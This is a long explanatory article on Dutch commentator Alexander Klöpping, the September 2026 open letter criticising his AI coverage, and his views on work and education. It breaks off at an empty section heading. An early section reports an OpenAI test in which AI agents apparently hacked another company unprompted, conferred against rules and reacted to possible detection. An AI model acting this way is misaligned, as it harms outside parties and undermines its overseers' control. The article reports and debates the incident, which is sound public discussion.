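# Alexander Klöpping on AI, Work, Education and the Netherlands

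## Who Klöpping is and why his role as AI explainer is disputed

Alexander Klöpping is a Dutch entrepreneur and technology commentator who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to a broad public on television, in a podcast and in a newsletter. He has firm views on what AI will do to jobs, schools and the Dutch economy. He is not an AI researcher. In September 2026, eleven Dutch academics, technologists and writers published an open letter objecting to his prominence, after a television appearance in which he discussed the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

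### Career and platforms

Klöpping became known for explaining new technology as a guest on De Wereld Draait Door, a daily talk show on Dutch public television that ended in 2020. He also co-founded Blendle, a news service that started in 2014 and sold newspaper and magazine articles one at a time. The French company Cafeyn took it over in 2020.

Since June 2023 he has made Poki, a podcast about AI, with Wietse Hage. For a time they published it as AI Report, which is also the name of the newsletter, so "AI Report" can mean either. Through television he also reaches people who have not chosen to follow the subject. He has a recurring item on Eva Jinek's talk show, which the public broadcaster AVROTROS airs on NPO 1 from Monday to Thursday at seven in the evening. The show's website, Eva (2026), groups these items under "AI met Alexander Klöpping" (AI with Alexander Klöpping). The 2025 items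 covered warfare in March, office work in April, the future of AI in May and a Dutch invention in September.

He also has commercial ties to the field he comments on, including a partnership with DEPT, a digital agency that does technology and marketing work for companies. DEPT stands to gain when its clients believe they must act on AI soon. That gives viewers a reason to know about the partnership, but it does not show that the partnership shapes what he says. His critics did not mention it in their letter. They wrote instead that being on television more often is good for his brand.

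### The hack, the resignation and the broadcast

Two pieces of news led up to the broadcast. In the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI, one of its AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) hacked another company during a test without a person telling it to. In NPO Radio 1's *AI-programma van OpenAI hackte tijdens test ander bedrijf*, the technology expert Bert Hubert was sceptical of the announcement. He said that about once a quarter an AI company reports that it has built something too dangerous for the world, and six months later the public can rent it, but he acknowledged that something had happened.

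On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and publicly accused the AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described shock waves through the industry and far beyond.

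Klöpping was a guest on Jinek's talk show, Eva, two days after the resignation. On the show's website, AVROTROS billed the item as being about the most dangerous hack in our history and quoted him in the headline: "Het is insane wat er is gebeurd" (it is insane what happened). The rest of this account comes from his critics, who chose quotations they wanted to object to. According to them, he stood before a large screen and said that the agents became more inventive, conferred with each other although they were not allowed to, and panicked at the thought that people might catch on. He said that OpenAI pulled the plug at some point. At the table, he added that everything was going to happen at once and much faster. He also discussed the chance that AI exterminates humanity, and said that some scientists even had a specific prediction.

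### The letter of 18 September

Eight days later, the Dutch current-affairs magazine Vrij Nederland published the letter as *AI-specialisten* (2026). In the headline, the writers say they have had enough of "Klöpping-corvee", or Klöpping duty. Felienne Hermans, professor of computer science education at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, made up the phrase as a joke in a chat group of AI professors, technology journalists and researchers. The writers say that whenever Klöpping has been on television, friends and relatives text them to ask whether it is really that dangerous. The next day, they say, reporters call with the same question, and the experts set about repairing the damage.

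Those who signed the letter with Hermans include Antal van den Bosch, a professor at Utrecht University who also develops AI; Iris van Rooij, professor of AI at Radboud University; and Cynthia Liem of Delft University of Technology. An information security specialist, a maker of software for medical devices, a journalist and several philosophers also signed. Some academics would support the letter only anonymously because they feared trouble on campus. The signatories connect this caution with the "Sagan effect", named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which colleagues take scientists less seriously if they spend much time addressing the public. They say Klöpping does not face this risk.

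The Vrij Nederland letter criticises Klöpping for telling a one-sided story, describing software as if it had human feelings and intentions (anthropomorphism), and passing on a prediction of human extinction without a source. It also complains that what it calls a flood of nonsense spoils both public debate and government policy.

Six of the eleven also have books to sell, which they mention beneath the letter, and three of those books were due out that September or October. This does not weaken their arguments, but it makes the remark about Klöpping's brand less significant.

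### Where the 10 per cent came from

Klöpping may never have said "10 per cent" on air. The Vrij Nederland letter reports that he mentioned scientists with a specific prediction, and adds that he was "probably" referring to an Anthropic employee who put the chance of extinction at about 10 per cent. The number is therefore the signatories' guess at what he meant, but a few lines later the letter argues against it as though it were part of his story. The complaint about sourcing still holds, because if the letter reports the broadcast correctly, viewers could not find out who the scientists were or how many there were.

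The employee must be Hubinger. Chen (2026) reports in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* that Hubinger personally puts the chance of human extinction through AI within the next decade at above 10 per cent, but the headline attributes the figure to Coxon and changes the deadline to 2030. The claim changed in similar ways in the Netherlands. A day after Klöpping's appearance, EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026) attributed it to Coxon's "colleagues", in the plural. On 16 September, Kuitenbrouwer (2026) treated the 10 per cent as common knowledge in *Stop de persen*, a column about the prime minister's use of AI in his social media posts. Several Dutch media thus helped one man's estimate pass as fact within about a week.

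The signatories also say that nobody offers any substantiation for the figure. No one can calculate it, because there are no past cases to count, and Hubinger gave a personal judgement. But he supported it by saying that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That may be a poor basis for a number, but it is an argument from someone whose job is to work on the problem, and the signatories do not discuss it.

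Hubinger is not alone. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of them gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent. These answers are also judgements, and researchers who are good at building models are not necessarily good at forecasting. The questions also covered permanent and severe loss of human power, and they set either no deadline or one of a hundred years, so the answers lend little support to a 10 per cent chance within a decade. They are enough to support the sentence the signatories attribute to Klöpping. Some scientists do have a specific prediction, and he could have named them.

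Jarno Duursma, a guest on EenVandaag whom the programme introduced as an AI expert, took a position between the two camps. He called the word "exterminate" far too big and "a bit of scaremongering", but he thought the concern was justified because AI systems pursuing a goal do creative and possibly dangerous things that their makers had not thought of. He put cyberattacks and biological weapons first among the dangers.

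### Can software panic?

The Vrij Nederland letter argues against anthropomorphizing AI on the grounds that being human resides in a body, which feels tension, love and hunger. It says that a computer program cannot panic because people feel panic in the heart, the lungs or the belly. It also cites two examples of how readily people see a mind where there is none. In the 1960s, users attributed humanity to ELIZA, a simple chatbot, and in a 1940s experiment known as the Heider-Simmel illusion, viewers attributed emotions to moving geometric figures.

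The linguist Marc van Oostendorp partly defended Klöpping on 26 September. In *Kunnen bots in paniek raken?*, Van Oostendorp (2026) objects that the signatories assert the bodily theory of panic without arguing for it. His counterexample is collective panic, in which people who would have stayed calm on their own can panic as a group, though a group has no heart or belly. The signatories could answer that each member of the group has both, but Van Oostendorp anticipates this by arguing that panic can spread between people only through the mind. On his account, a person notices that others are nervous and becomes nervous too, and the racing heart follows. Psychologists have disagreed about that order since William James put the body first in 1884, so the question remains open.

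Van Oostendorp's other objection supports Klöpping more strongly. He thinks the signatories confuse a scientific claim with a metaphor. It would be wrong to say that science had now proved panic in bots, and he finds it sounder to say that people interpret the bots' behaviour as panic. But a presenter explaining a complicated chain of events will still borrow words from human behaviour, just as people say that the lawnmower does not feel like it today. He concedes to the signatories that, with AI in particular, people may take such images too literally and forget that they are dealing with a device.

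The complaint is strongest at that concession, because few people believe that a lawnmower has moods, whereas ELIZA's users did believe something like that about the program. But the signatories put very different expressions on one list. "Panic" attributes a feeling, while "on their own initiative" can mean that no person gave the order, which agrees with what OpenAI reported. A presenter could drop "panic" and keep "on their own initiative" without making the incident seem less serious.

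The signatories do have a substantive reply on the incident. They write that an agent always depends on ordinary infrastructure, such as a network connection, which people can monitor and shut off. They ask whether the models really escaped or whether OpenAI lacked good monitoring tools. They also find it odd that Klöpping said both that control was lost and that OpenAI stopped the experiment. Yet by their own account, OpenAI stopped it after the hack, when it discovered what was going on. Poor monitoring is one way to lose control of a system, so the two descriptions are more compatible than the signatories suggest. Their argument is stronger when they say that an incident of this kind is far from a machine plotting its escape, let alone from extinction.

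No reply from Klöpping turned up in the press in the weeks after the letter, though he may have answered in his own podcast or newsletter.

### One-sidedness and the room for others

The Vrij Nederland letter compares AI to climate change, which a meteorologist, a historian and a political scientist would each explain differently. It suggests that Jinek could invite a philosopher or an educationalist to talk about what intelligence is. It cites the philosopher Mary Midgley, for whom "intelligence", unlike "temperature", does not name a single measurable property. If she is right, a claim such as "AI is becoming smarter than people" has no clear meaning, and the letter says that Klöpping makes this claim repeatedly.

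This is a fair criticism of the slogan. It applies less to the subject of the broadcast, because whether an agent can break into a company's systems does not depend on how intelligence is defined. The same is true of the dangers Duursma listed.

It is harder to judge whether Klöpping crowds out other experts. Hubert had discussed the hack on national radio in the summer, and Duursma spoke to EenVandaag the day after Klöpping's appearance. One week after the letter, the digital strategist Ilyaz Nasrullah, who had signed it, was the guest in a twelve-minute radio item, Dit is de Dag's *Bangmakerij over AI is onterecht zegt deze schrijver* (2026). He argued that people overestimate what AI can do and that the danger lies in the people behind it. In one of the letter's own anecdotes, somebody asks a signatory whether they really have to be in the newspaper every week. The sceptics do get heard,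 then, but they lack a regular place on an early-evening talk show and a say before the public is alarmed. Van Oostendorp doubts that this has much to do with Klöpping or with AI. He writes that talk shows long ago stopped choosing guests for the content, and that academics are missing from them on nearly every subject.

The signatories name no law, budget or decision that went wrong because of something Klöpping said. They are more concrete about the harm to public debate, arguing that frightening images are easy to put on a big screen, go viral and leave no room for the questions that matter. Baijens (2026), in *De goocheltruc van het AI-doemdenken*, quotes a similar complaint by the science journalist Bennie Mols about coverage of the hack in general. Mols writes that the image of AI slipping out of human control draws attention away from the people and companies that decide what AI can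 and may do.

That may well be true of much of the coverage, but it does not fit Coxon's resignation well, because he was accusing the companies. The suspicion that doom is a form of marketing, stated outright in the headline of Nasrullah's radio interview, has the same problem. The pattern Hubert describes, of alarming announcements followed by a product launch, is a reason to distrust a company's press release. It does not explain why an employee would resign, or why the head of alignment research would publicly admit that his employer has no plan.

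### From cool apps to extinction

The Vrij Nederland letter says in passing that Klöpping until recently "always" had a positive story about a cool new app. That fits the role that made him famous, but it is too strong for the eighteen months before the letter. On 4 March 2025 he discussed the influence of AI on warfare on the programme Eva, and AVROTROS quoted him in its headline as saying that the big technology companies want to take part in war. Six weeks later he showed how AI takes over an office job by setting up a marketing agency named after the programme. A demonstration like that can be cheerful or grim, so the item on war is the better counterexample.

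Klöpping had therefore begun to cover darker subjects well before the hack and the resignation, though extinction was a large further step. The difference probably matters less to the signatories than it seems. They object to the claim that AI is enormously powerful and improving fast, which he can make as easily when discussing a handy app as when discussing human extinction.

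## What he says AI will do to jobs and knowledge work

Klöpping claims that AI is powerful and improving fast, which would directly affect knowledge work, or paid work that mainly involves handling information, such as writing, programming or advice. He has shown audiences at least twice that AI can do some of this work. Whether people will lose their jobs is a separate question, and public discussion often confuses three claims: that AI changes the tasks within a job, that AI removes jobs, and that people who use AI replace people who do not. All three can be true at once, in different occupations, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

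### From a good idea to the "last invention"

In the spring of 2025, the podcast ran three episodes about work in three weeks, all listed on the podcast site Podric. According to its title, the 20 March episode was about how, thanks to AI, a good idea is enough for people who can't program. An episode a week later covered "the future of work", and one on 10 April covered a company that had made its staff use AI. In mid-April, Klöpping set up his AI marketing agency on Jinek's programme.

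The episode titles are poor evidence of what Klöpping himself thinks, because they are advertisements for a programme with two hosts. Only the title of 20 March contains a claim, and it is about who can make software. This does not mean that programmers will lose their work, because people may use AI to build small programs that they would never have paid a programmer to make. The marketing agency demonstration is better evidence, since Klöpping made it himself. It covered the things an agency produces, but a television item can hardly show the rest of the business, such as keeping a difficult client or answering for a campaign that goes wrong.

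In *Poki* on 7 May 2026, Klöpping and Hage announced an episode titled "Anthropic: de laatste uitvinding komt in 2028" (the last invention comes in 2028). The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people need ever make. The title probably refers to a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same day that Clark saw at least a 60 per cent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

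If that is the source, the title presents Clark's estimate as a fixed date, although he allowed up to a 40 per cent chance that it would not happen by then. His forecast was also about AI research, a small part of knowledge work. A system that can train a better version of itself might speed up progress everywhere else, so the forecast is relevant to other jobs, but it does not cover when an accountancy firm or a town hall would notice.

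Two more episodes followed that month. Klöpping built a website with Claude in the 21 May episode, according to its description, and on 28 May he and Hage asked whether everyone in the Netherlands should get AI for free, which does not establish their position. When he told Jinek's viewers in September 2026 that everything was going to happen at once and much faster, he was discussing the hack and AI agents, not employment. None of these titles and descriptions gives a number of jobs that will disappear or a year by which they will be gone, or shows that he changed his mind about work. The marketing agency and the website, thirteen months apart, are both examples of AI producing something an office worker would otherwise be paid to produce.

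### Which tasks AI can take over

That is a claim about tasks, and the economics journal ESB published a useful way to test how widely it applies, by Mark Levels, a professor at Maastricht University and the Netherlands Defence Academy, and Tim Schokker, who advises the Ministry of Education. In *AI vraagt om herziening van expertiseontwikkeling* (2026), they ask two questions about every task. The first is how much human involvement it still needs: none, someone to check the result, or someone whose judgement is essential. The second is whether it takes explicit knowledge, which can go into a manual, or tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. Together, the answers to these questions give six outcomes.

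| | AI can do the task alone | A person must check | Human judgement is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Substitution: jobs disappear | Levelling | Risky levelling |
| Tacit knowledge | No effect | Risk of deskilling | Strengthening of expertise |

Levelling means that people with less expertise can do work that used to require a lot of it, for example when AI suggests a diagnosis or assesses the clauses of a contract. It becomes risky when explicit rules have to be applied to ambiguous cases. A content moderator can look up the rule against hate speech, but has no rule for recognising satire. Deskilling happens when experts follow the AI and stop using their own judgement. AI can also strengthen expertise, for example when a family doctor lets it list possible diagnoses and then weighs them using years of experience and knowledge of the patient.

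The "no effect" cell is a little odd, because a task that AI can do entirely alone can hardly depend on knowledge that nobody can write down. A more practical problem is that tasks move between columns as models become more reliable. Work that a person had to check this year may need no checking next year. Levels and Schokker say people are needed because language models make things up, carry bias from their training data and reason in ways that nobody can follow. The papers they cite for this are from 2019 to 2024, which is old for this subject.

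Research on whole labour markets finds that the content of work is changing. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) used more than 75 million online vacancies from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. The number in which employers asked for AI skills rose by 29 per cent between 2018 and 2023, and employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making and leadership alongside those skills. The number of adverts also rose in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the data end about a year after the release of ChatGPT, so they cover hardly any of the period in which AI could do what Klöpping demonstrated.

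### A junior programmer's job, task by task

The job of a junior programmer is a useful example because the podcast included the claim that a good idea is enough, and Levels and Schokker name basic programming among the work that AI will probably remove. The tasks below are illustrative and sorted by Levels and Schokker's classification. The last column shows what would follow if a good idea were literally enough.

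| Task | Place in the classification | If a good idea were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Build a web form from a clear description | Explicit knowledge, AI can do it alone: substitution | Whoever has the idea makes the form with AI |
| Repair a known fault in payment software | Explicit knowledge, a person must check: levelling | The same person repairs it, without being able to check the repair |
| Apply privacy rules to an unusual customer file | Explicit rules, judgement essential: risky levelling | The same person follows the rule and may miss the exception |
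| Estimate whether a change will break an old system | Tacit knowledge, a person must check: risk of deskilling | Nobody with experience looks at the estimate |
| Find out what a client really needs | Tacit knowledge, judgement essential: strengthening | This is where the good idea comes from, so the task remains |

The slogan and the classification lead to the same conclusion about the web form and the client, but to different conclusions about everything in between, where the result may look finished to somebody who cannot program and still be wrong. Klöpping's website belongs near the top of the table because he knew what he wanted, he could see whether the page worked, and a failure would have done little harm. A demonstration of that kind is fair, but it only covers the tasks on which AI does best.

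Even if we sort tasks correctly, we can't tell from that how many jobs will remain. Suppose that ten junior programmers each spend half their week on routine code, that AI takes over all of it, and that checking its output takes each of them a tenth of the week. The remaining work would keep six people busy. The firm could then dismiss four people or stop replacing those who leave. With the same change in tasks, it could also keep all ten and build more software, if customers want it at the lower price.

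AI may also make it harder for beginners to become experts. Levels and Schokker describe how people traditionally start with routine work, learn to see patterns in it and slowly take on harder cases. A junior programmer, for example, learns to judge the old system by building web forms. If AI takes over this work, a firm saves money now but may have nobody to do the checking in ten years.

### Whether jobs are already disappearing

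The best evidence that AI is replacing workers comes from this group. Levels and Schokker cite two studies from 2025, one by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford and one by Bouke Klein Teeselink on the United Kingdom. Both found that fewer people were entering junior technology jobs, in some cases at lower starting salaries. In the Netherlands, Groenewegen and colleagues (2026) found signs that employment has also fallen among young people in occupations sensitive to AI. Levels and Schokker expect some kinds of work to disappear, including data entry, standard translations, reports that follow a template and customer service for structured questions. They also include some work with high starting pay, such as junior posts at law firms and banks.

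They add that not everybody is convinced, and name the economists Salomons and Van den Berge (2026). They do not explain that doubt, but one possible reason is that firms trying to save money often start by hiring fewer beginners, since that is easier than dismissing people. A fall in junior hiring after the arrival of ChatGPT could therefore be due to AI or to something else. Erasmus Magazine's *The impact of AI on entry-level jobs* similarly says that the job market for Dutch students starting work has changed, and not only because of AI.

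The Dutch unemployment figures give some support to both sides. PwC's *Minder banen voor jongeren*, which uses data from Statistics Netherlands, reports that unemployment among people aged 20 to 25 rose from 5.7 per cent in 2022 to 7.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the largest rise in percentage points of any age group. But the rise was proportionally just as steep among people aged 35 to 40, who are well past their first job, from 2.4 to 3.4 per cent. Among those aged 25 to 30, many of whom are starting careers after university, unemployment rose only from 4.0 to 4.6 per cent. The increase among the youngest workers was also steady, at about half a point a year, while AI systems improved enormously over the same period. These figures do not look like a wave of AI unemployment, although they cover every occupation and so could hide a real loss of junior programming jobs.

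Vacancies point more clearly to an effect, though less clearly than they first seem to. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), the quartile of Dutch occupations most exposed to AI had 4.5 times as many postings in 2025 as in 2018, compared with 10.1 times in the third quartile. PwC concludes that postings grew faster where exposure was lower. If PwC numbers the quartiles from least to most exposed, however, postings grew fastest in the second most exposed group, so growth did not steadily fall as exposure rose. Dutch hiring also cannot have grown tenfold in seven years, so part of the growth must reflect changes in how employers publish vacancies and how the data firm collects them.

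Company announcements are even weaker evidence. When the Dutch navigation company TomTom said in the summer of 2025 that it would cut about 300 positions, the broadcaster NOS wrote in its headline that AI was taking over the work. Two researchers responded with opinion pieces calling for a more nuanced debate, which Universiteit Leiden's *AI is taking over our jobs* (2025) brought together. Employers who reorganised at the end of that year had mixed motives, according to *AI-gebruik blijft stijgen, begeleiding blijft achter* by UWV, the Dutch employment agency. They wanted to save money because wages or energy had become expensive, and looked to AI to soften the consequences. UWV expects AI to affect work in every sector but seldom to replace it entirely, and it does not foresee mass unemployment.

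Inklaar (2026), in *Productiviteitswinst door AI op microniveau levert nog geen macrowonder op*, cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nearly 70 per cent of the firms used AI, and more than 80 per cent of those saw no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives did expect a productivity gain of 1.4 per cent in the period ahead. They may have overlooked a few junior vacancies that they never opened, and three years is a short time. Still, their answers make it hard to believe that AI has already taken over office work on a large scale, even if individual demonstrations are convincing.

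Change could still happen quickly, since past employment figures are of little use in predicting the effects of models that came out last month. But Levels and Schokker note that the pace also depends on what AI costs, on policy and on whether organisations manage to build it into their work. Even when a model improves overnight, a hospital or an insurer still has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

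### Losing a job to someone who uses AI

The third claim, that AI won't take your job but somebody who knows how to use it will, is the most comforting of the three because it gives people something to do. Thomas Vervaet, an adviser at VLAIO, the Flemish government's agency for innovation and enterprise, repeats it in the agency's podcast for entrepreneurs, *Co-intelligentie*, and calls it a slogan that one hears a lot. In a career guide for students at Dutch technical universities, De Bont likewise tells recent graduates not to worry about AI taking jobs, but warns that someone more skilled with AI can replace them (van der Velt, 2026, *You can be replaced by someone who has a better comprehension*). Neither source is enough to attribute the slogan to Klöpping.

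The slogan holds only if the employer still wants a person. That is a reasonable assumption for work in which somebody must check the output or exercise judgement. But using AI does not help a data-entry clerk if the system needs no clerk, or a junior programmer if the firm has stopped hiring juniors. The falling intake that Levels and Schokker report therefore counts against the slogan, if AI is the cause.

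The slogan also leaves out what the person knows about the work. In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2024), experienced recruiters did better with an inaccurate AI they had to check than with an accurate one they followed more or less blindly. A study by Vendraminelli and colleagues (2025) found that AI helped beginners develop ideas and analyse a problem, but that they hit a "wall" when carrying out the task required experience. Levels and Schokker, who cite both, add that nobody can spot an AI's errors in a field they do not understand. An expert who uses AI carefully may well replace an expert who refuses to, but a novice who uses AI is less of a threat than the slogan suggests.

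The vacancies LISER studied are consistent with this, since employers asked for AI skills together with judgement. But researchers cannot tell from counting adverts who lost a job to whom. To learn that, they would have to follow people in the same occupation, some who use AI and some who don't, and see who is still employed some years later.

### Advice to workers and employers

Klöpping's clearest link to practical advice is his foreword to the Dutch edition of *Co-Intelligence* by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. The foreword recommends the book, but the advice is Mollick's, and Klöpping doesn't necessarily endorse all of it. Vervaet summarises the advice in four rules for VLAIO: try AI on everything you do, keep a person in charge of the process, treat the AI as a conversation partner with a clearly defined role, and assume that today's AI is the worst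 you will ever use.

The rule about keeping a person in charge agrees with most of the research above. The rule about constant practice also makes sense, because the limits of AI are irregular. Vervaet recalls getting replies from ChatGPT that it could make a PowerPoint presentation when it could not, until one day it could. Treating AI as a conversation partner can produce better answers, as when a manager describes the applicant and the company before asking for interview questions, but it also encourages the habit of seeing AI as a person, which the signatories of the Vrij Nederland letter object to.

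Vervaet advises employers to encourage the AI use that already goes on without their knowledge, and warns them to use at least a paid licence for confidential documents. The company in the episode of 10 April 2025 went much further and made AI compulsory. Such a rule will cover tasks where AI helps, but also tasks that people are better off practising without it.

The Social and Economic Council (SER), in which employers, trade unions and independent experts advise the Dutch government, put more emphasis on who decides. Its *AI en werk* (May 2025) recommended investing in the development and use of AI, putting dignified work at the centre, continuing to learn together, and preparing for the possibility that some groups gain while others lose. The SER expects some jobs to come under pressure, new ones to appear, and groups of people to have to find other work. It cites translators as one example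 of falling demand.

The SER thinks much of the outcome depends on what an employer does with the time AI saves. Staff may lose their jobs, work harder, or have time for the parts of the job they find worthwhile. The same technology can relieve one worker of a tedious task and subject another, in a distribution centre, to constant instructions and assessments. The SER therefore wants employers and workers to choose AI applications together. It also warns against treating AI as a miracle cure for low productivity, partly because checking its output creates new work.

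This advice is vague in places. The council wrote that the effects on learning at work would become clear only in practice, although it had already seen that AI could take over the tasks of interns and junior staff. Levels and Schokker, writing a year later, are more specific. They want employers to make sure beginners can still become experts, with the help of mentors and periods of working without AI. People whose work disappears would have to retrain for sectors that are short of staff and less sensitive to AI, such as health care, technical trades and education. They write that some people will find this harder than others, and that older workers and people who struggle with numbers will need extra help.

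## What he says about AI in schools and universities

The problem of how beginners become experts starts at school, because pupils can have a chatbot write their essays as easily as firms can have AI write their routine code. Klöpping has written very little about this. His clearest statement is one sentence in his foreword to the Dutch edition of Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, where he writes that it is suddenly imaginable for every pupil in the Netherlands to get the best one-to-one teaching from AI teachers. The foreword doesn't cover homework, cheating, what pupils should still learn without AI, or what schools should do. He may well have said more in the podcast.

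Felienne Hermans and Iris van Rooij, two of the academics who signed the letter against him in September 2026, have much more to say about education than he does and are far more wary of AI in the classroom.

### The foreword to *Co-Intelligence*

The book reached a wide audience. The first Dutch edition came out in September 2024, and the publisher had printed it fourteen times by July 2025. In the foreword, Klöpping mentions using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so he presumably wrote it for the first edition. The foreword still opens the 2026 edition, but the opinion in it is old for this subject.

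The sentence about pupils comes first in a short list of reasons for optimism, before new medicines, new materials and help with the climate and energy crisis. He then lists reasons for pessimism: filter bubbles, criminals and hostile governments, the power of technology companies and the energy that AI consumes. He does not include the possibility that pupils might learn less. He adds that it all leaves him very confused. "Imaginable" is also a cautious word, and he does not write that AI should replace human teachers.

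Klöpping also expects that AI will soon edit all the information people take in. Anyone who finds an hour-long podcast too long can have AI cut it to half an hour, and he expects the same for news, books, films and lectures. Shortened lectures could be convenient for revision, but a student who has AI halve a lecture also lets it select what matters, and a newcomer to the subject will hardly notice what is missing.

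He mainly advises people to start using AI today, and to use it every day, so they understand how it will change their work and lives over the next two years. He is addressing adults who work with information, and it would be a stretch to read this as advice to fourteen-year-olds. Programmers he knows tell him they do the same job in half the time it took two years earlier, and he expects lawyers, journalists, marketers and accountants to go through something similar.

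The way he wrote the foreword reveals more about schoolwork than most of its content. In a postscript, he explains that he spoke a muddled story into a microphone and gave Claude the transcript, along with a description of his style that Claude had drawn up from his earlier pieces. He told it to remove repetition, order everything more logically and make the story coherent, without changing the content. Then he touched up the result. The opinions are therefore his, though Claude may have chosen a word such as "best".

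This is a reasonable way to work for an experienced commentator who discloses it, but for a pupil, putting muddled thoughts in order is most of the exercise. A school that allowed the same method would have to decide whether to mark the ideas or the writing, a choice Klöpping does not discuss.

### Which ideas are Mollick's

Klöpping adopts two ideas that he credits to Mollick: that understanding AI takes three sleepless nights, and that today's AI is the worst you will ever use. Mollick also discusses AI teachers in his introduction, but more cautiously than Klöpping. He writes that they may eventually change teaching drastically, whereas Klöpping imagines the best teaching for every pupil.

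Mollick bases his view on his own classes. Four days after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he demonstrated it to his entrepreneurship students. Within two days, several of them had asked it to explain confusing concepts to them as if they were ten. They stopped raising their hands because they could ask the AI later instead of risking looking foolish in class. Every essay was suddenly grammatically perfect, though the references were often wrong.

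He also tried ChatGPT as a teacher. In a one-paragraph prompt, he told it to run a negotiation exercise, play the other party, mark his answers and adjust the difficulty to how well he did. He estimated that it managed 80 per cent of what his team had taken months to build. He was judging the quality of the exercise, and did not measure whether anyone negotiated better afterwards.

The advisers in VLAIO's podcast take from the book that homework as we know it is over, because twelve-year-olds will use ChatGPT for it too. They also discuss Mollick's comparison with the calculator, which let teachers pay less attention to the sums and more to the method, and gave them time to go deeper into proofs. Vervaet concludes that teachers should assess how somebody arrived at a result. The comparison is limited, though, because a calculator does one step of a maths problem, while a chatbot can also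 write the explanation of the method.

Vervaet has a more promising example from his own office. Colleagues had an AI system turn material that everyone had to know into a multiple-choice quiz, which explained each wrong answer. Some were still going after fifty questions because they had not realised the quiz had no end. Here the AI asks the questions and the learner has to answer them. None of this, from the calculator to the quiz, is in Klöpping's foreword.

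### Hermans on teachers, skills and facts

Hermans, a professor, also teaches at a secondary school in Rotterdam one day a week and created the programming language Hedy, according to a Meetup announcement for one of her talks. Computers were already marking programming assignments when she was a student. In VU Amsterdam's *Felienne Hermans on human-centred education in the age of AI*, she gives the example of a program that rejects a whole answer because of a misplaced full stop, where a teacher could follow the student's reasoning and award half the marks. A teacher who leaves marking to software also no longer sees how students learn.

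Hermans wants schools to first ask whether they want AI at all when somebody proposes it as a solution. Much of her case rests on the relationship between teacher and student. You write an essay for the person who will read it, and in a tutorial you sometimes ask a question only because nobody else does and you feel bad for the teacher, but you still learn from it. Mollick's students lost this when they stopped raising their hands, though a shy student may now get an explanation they would never have asked for in class.

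She also draws on Harry Braverman's theory of deskilling. A shoemaker used to make the whole shoe, but on an assembly line each worker made only a small part, and much of the craft disappeared. Hermans fears the same for students who outsource essays and presentations, because they miss out on knowledge that could give them ideas years later. The argument is stronger for schools than for factories, because the assembly line at least produced cheaper shoes, while the only useful product of a school essay is what the pupil learns from writing it.

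Hermans thinks students who want to learn to work with AI should first learn as many facts as possible, so that they can recognise its mistakes. Models make fewer mistakes now than when ChatGPT came out, but students still need this knowledge, because people are less likely to look for errors that have become rare. Hermans also wants people to learn programming so that they can make things themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in the title of Klöpping's March 2025 podcast episode that a good idea is enough.

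In October 2026, Hermans contributed to *Als wij denken* (If we think), a book in which fifty experts, teachers and pupils describe their experiences with AI, according to NPO Radio 1's *Maakt AI het onderwijs kapot?* (2026). Its subtitle promises responsible use of generative AI in education, but Van Oostendorp writes in *Kunstmatige intelligentie als de ultieme Verelendung van het onderwijs* (2026) that the essays by Hermans and Radboud University professor Mark Dingemanse suggest it may be most responsible not to use it at all.

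Van Oostendorp, who had partly defended Klöpping in September, is closer to Hermans here. He thinks AI is causing a crisis in education that has not yet reached its low point, and he wants to use it as a reason to return to classes of at most fifteen people around a blackboard. In a class that small, a teacher would see pupils think and write, and cheating would be difficult. Such classes would also require many more teachers, and the sector is already short of them. This shortage is the best argument for Klöpping's AI teacher, because no country can afford a human tutor for every child.

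### Van Rooij and Guest on universities

Van Rooij's objections are more about who decides. In June 2025, she and other academics, including the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest of Radboud University, called on universities in an open letter to stop adopting AI uncritically. They asked their employers to keep AI out of university software and to ban it for student assignments, as universities already do with essay mills, companies that write essays for money. They think students need time and space to do the work themselves. They also asked for the freedom to refuse AI in their own teaching and research, and for a debate free of industry funding.

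Guest, van Rooij and colleagues set out the reasons in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025). They recall that society took up tobacco, combustion engines and social media in the name of progress, and that scientists now regret helping or keeping quiet. They see the same happening with AI. Microsoft adds chatbots to its office software, staff and students have no say in it, and universities do not treat refusal as a legitimate position. They argue that a university fails at its job if it passes technology companies' marketing on to its students, and that it should instead counter that marketing and protect critical thinking, expertise, academic freedom and scientific integrity.

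The historical examples are a good reason to examine a product before everyone depends on it, but a weaker reason to ban it, since the combustion engine also brought ambulances and cheap food. The open letter's claim that AI lacks the abilities its makers advertise is also less convincing now, because the models have improved so much since June 2025. But the argument about consent does not depend on how good the models are, because a university could be wrong to force even an excellent chatbot on a lecturer who had reasons to refuse.

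Lecturers can't supervise essays that students write at home, so enforcing a ban on AI would push universities towards oral exams and writing in class. Vervaet, who is enthusiastic about AI, reaches a similar conclusion when he advises assessing the process.

### An experiment with a thousand pupils

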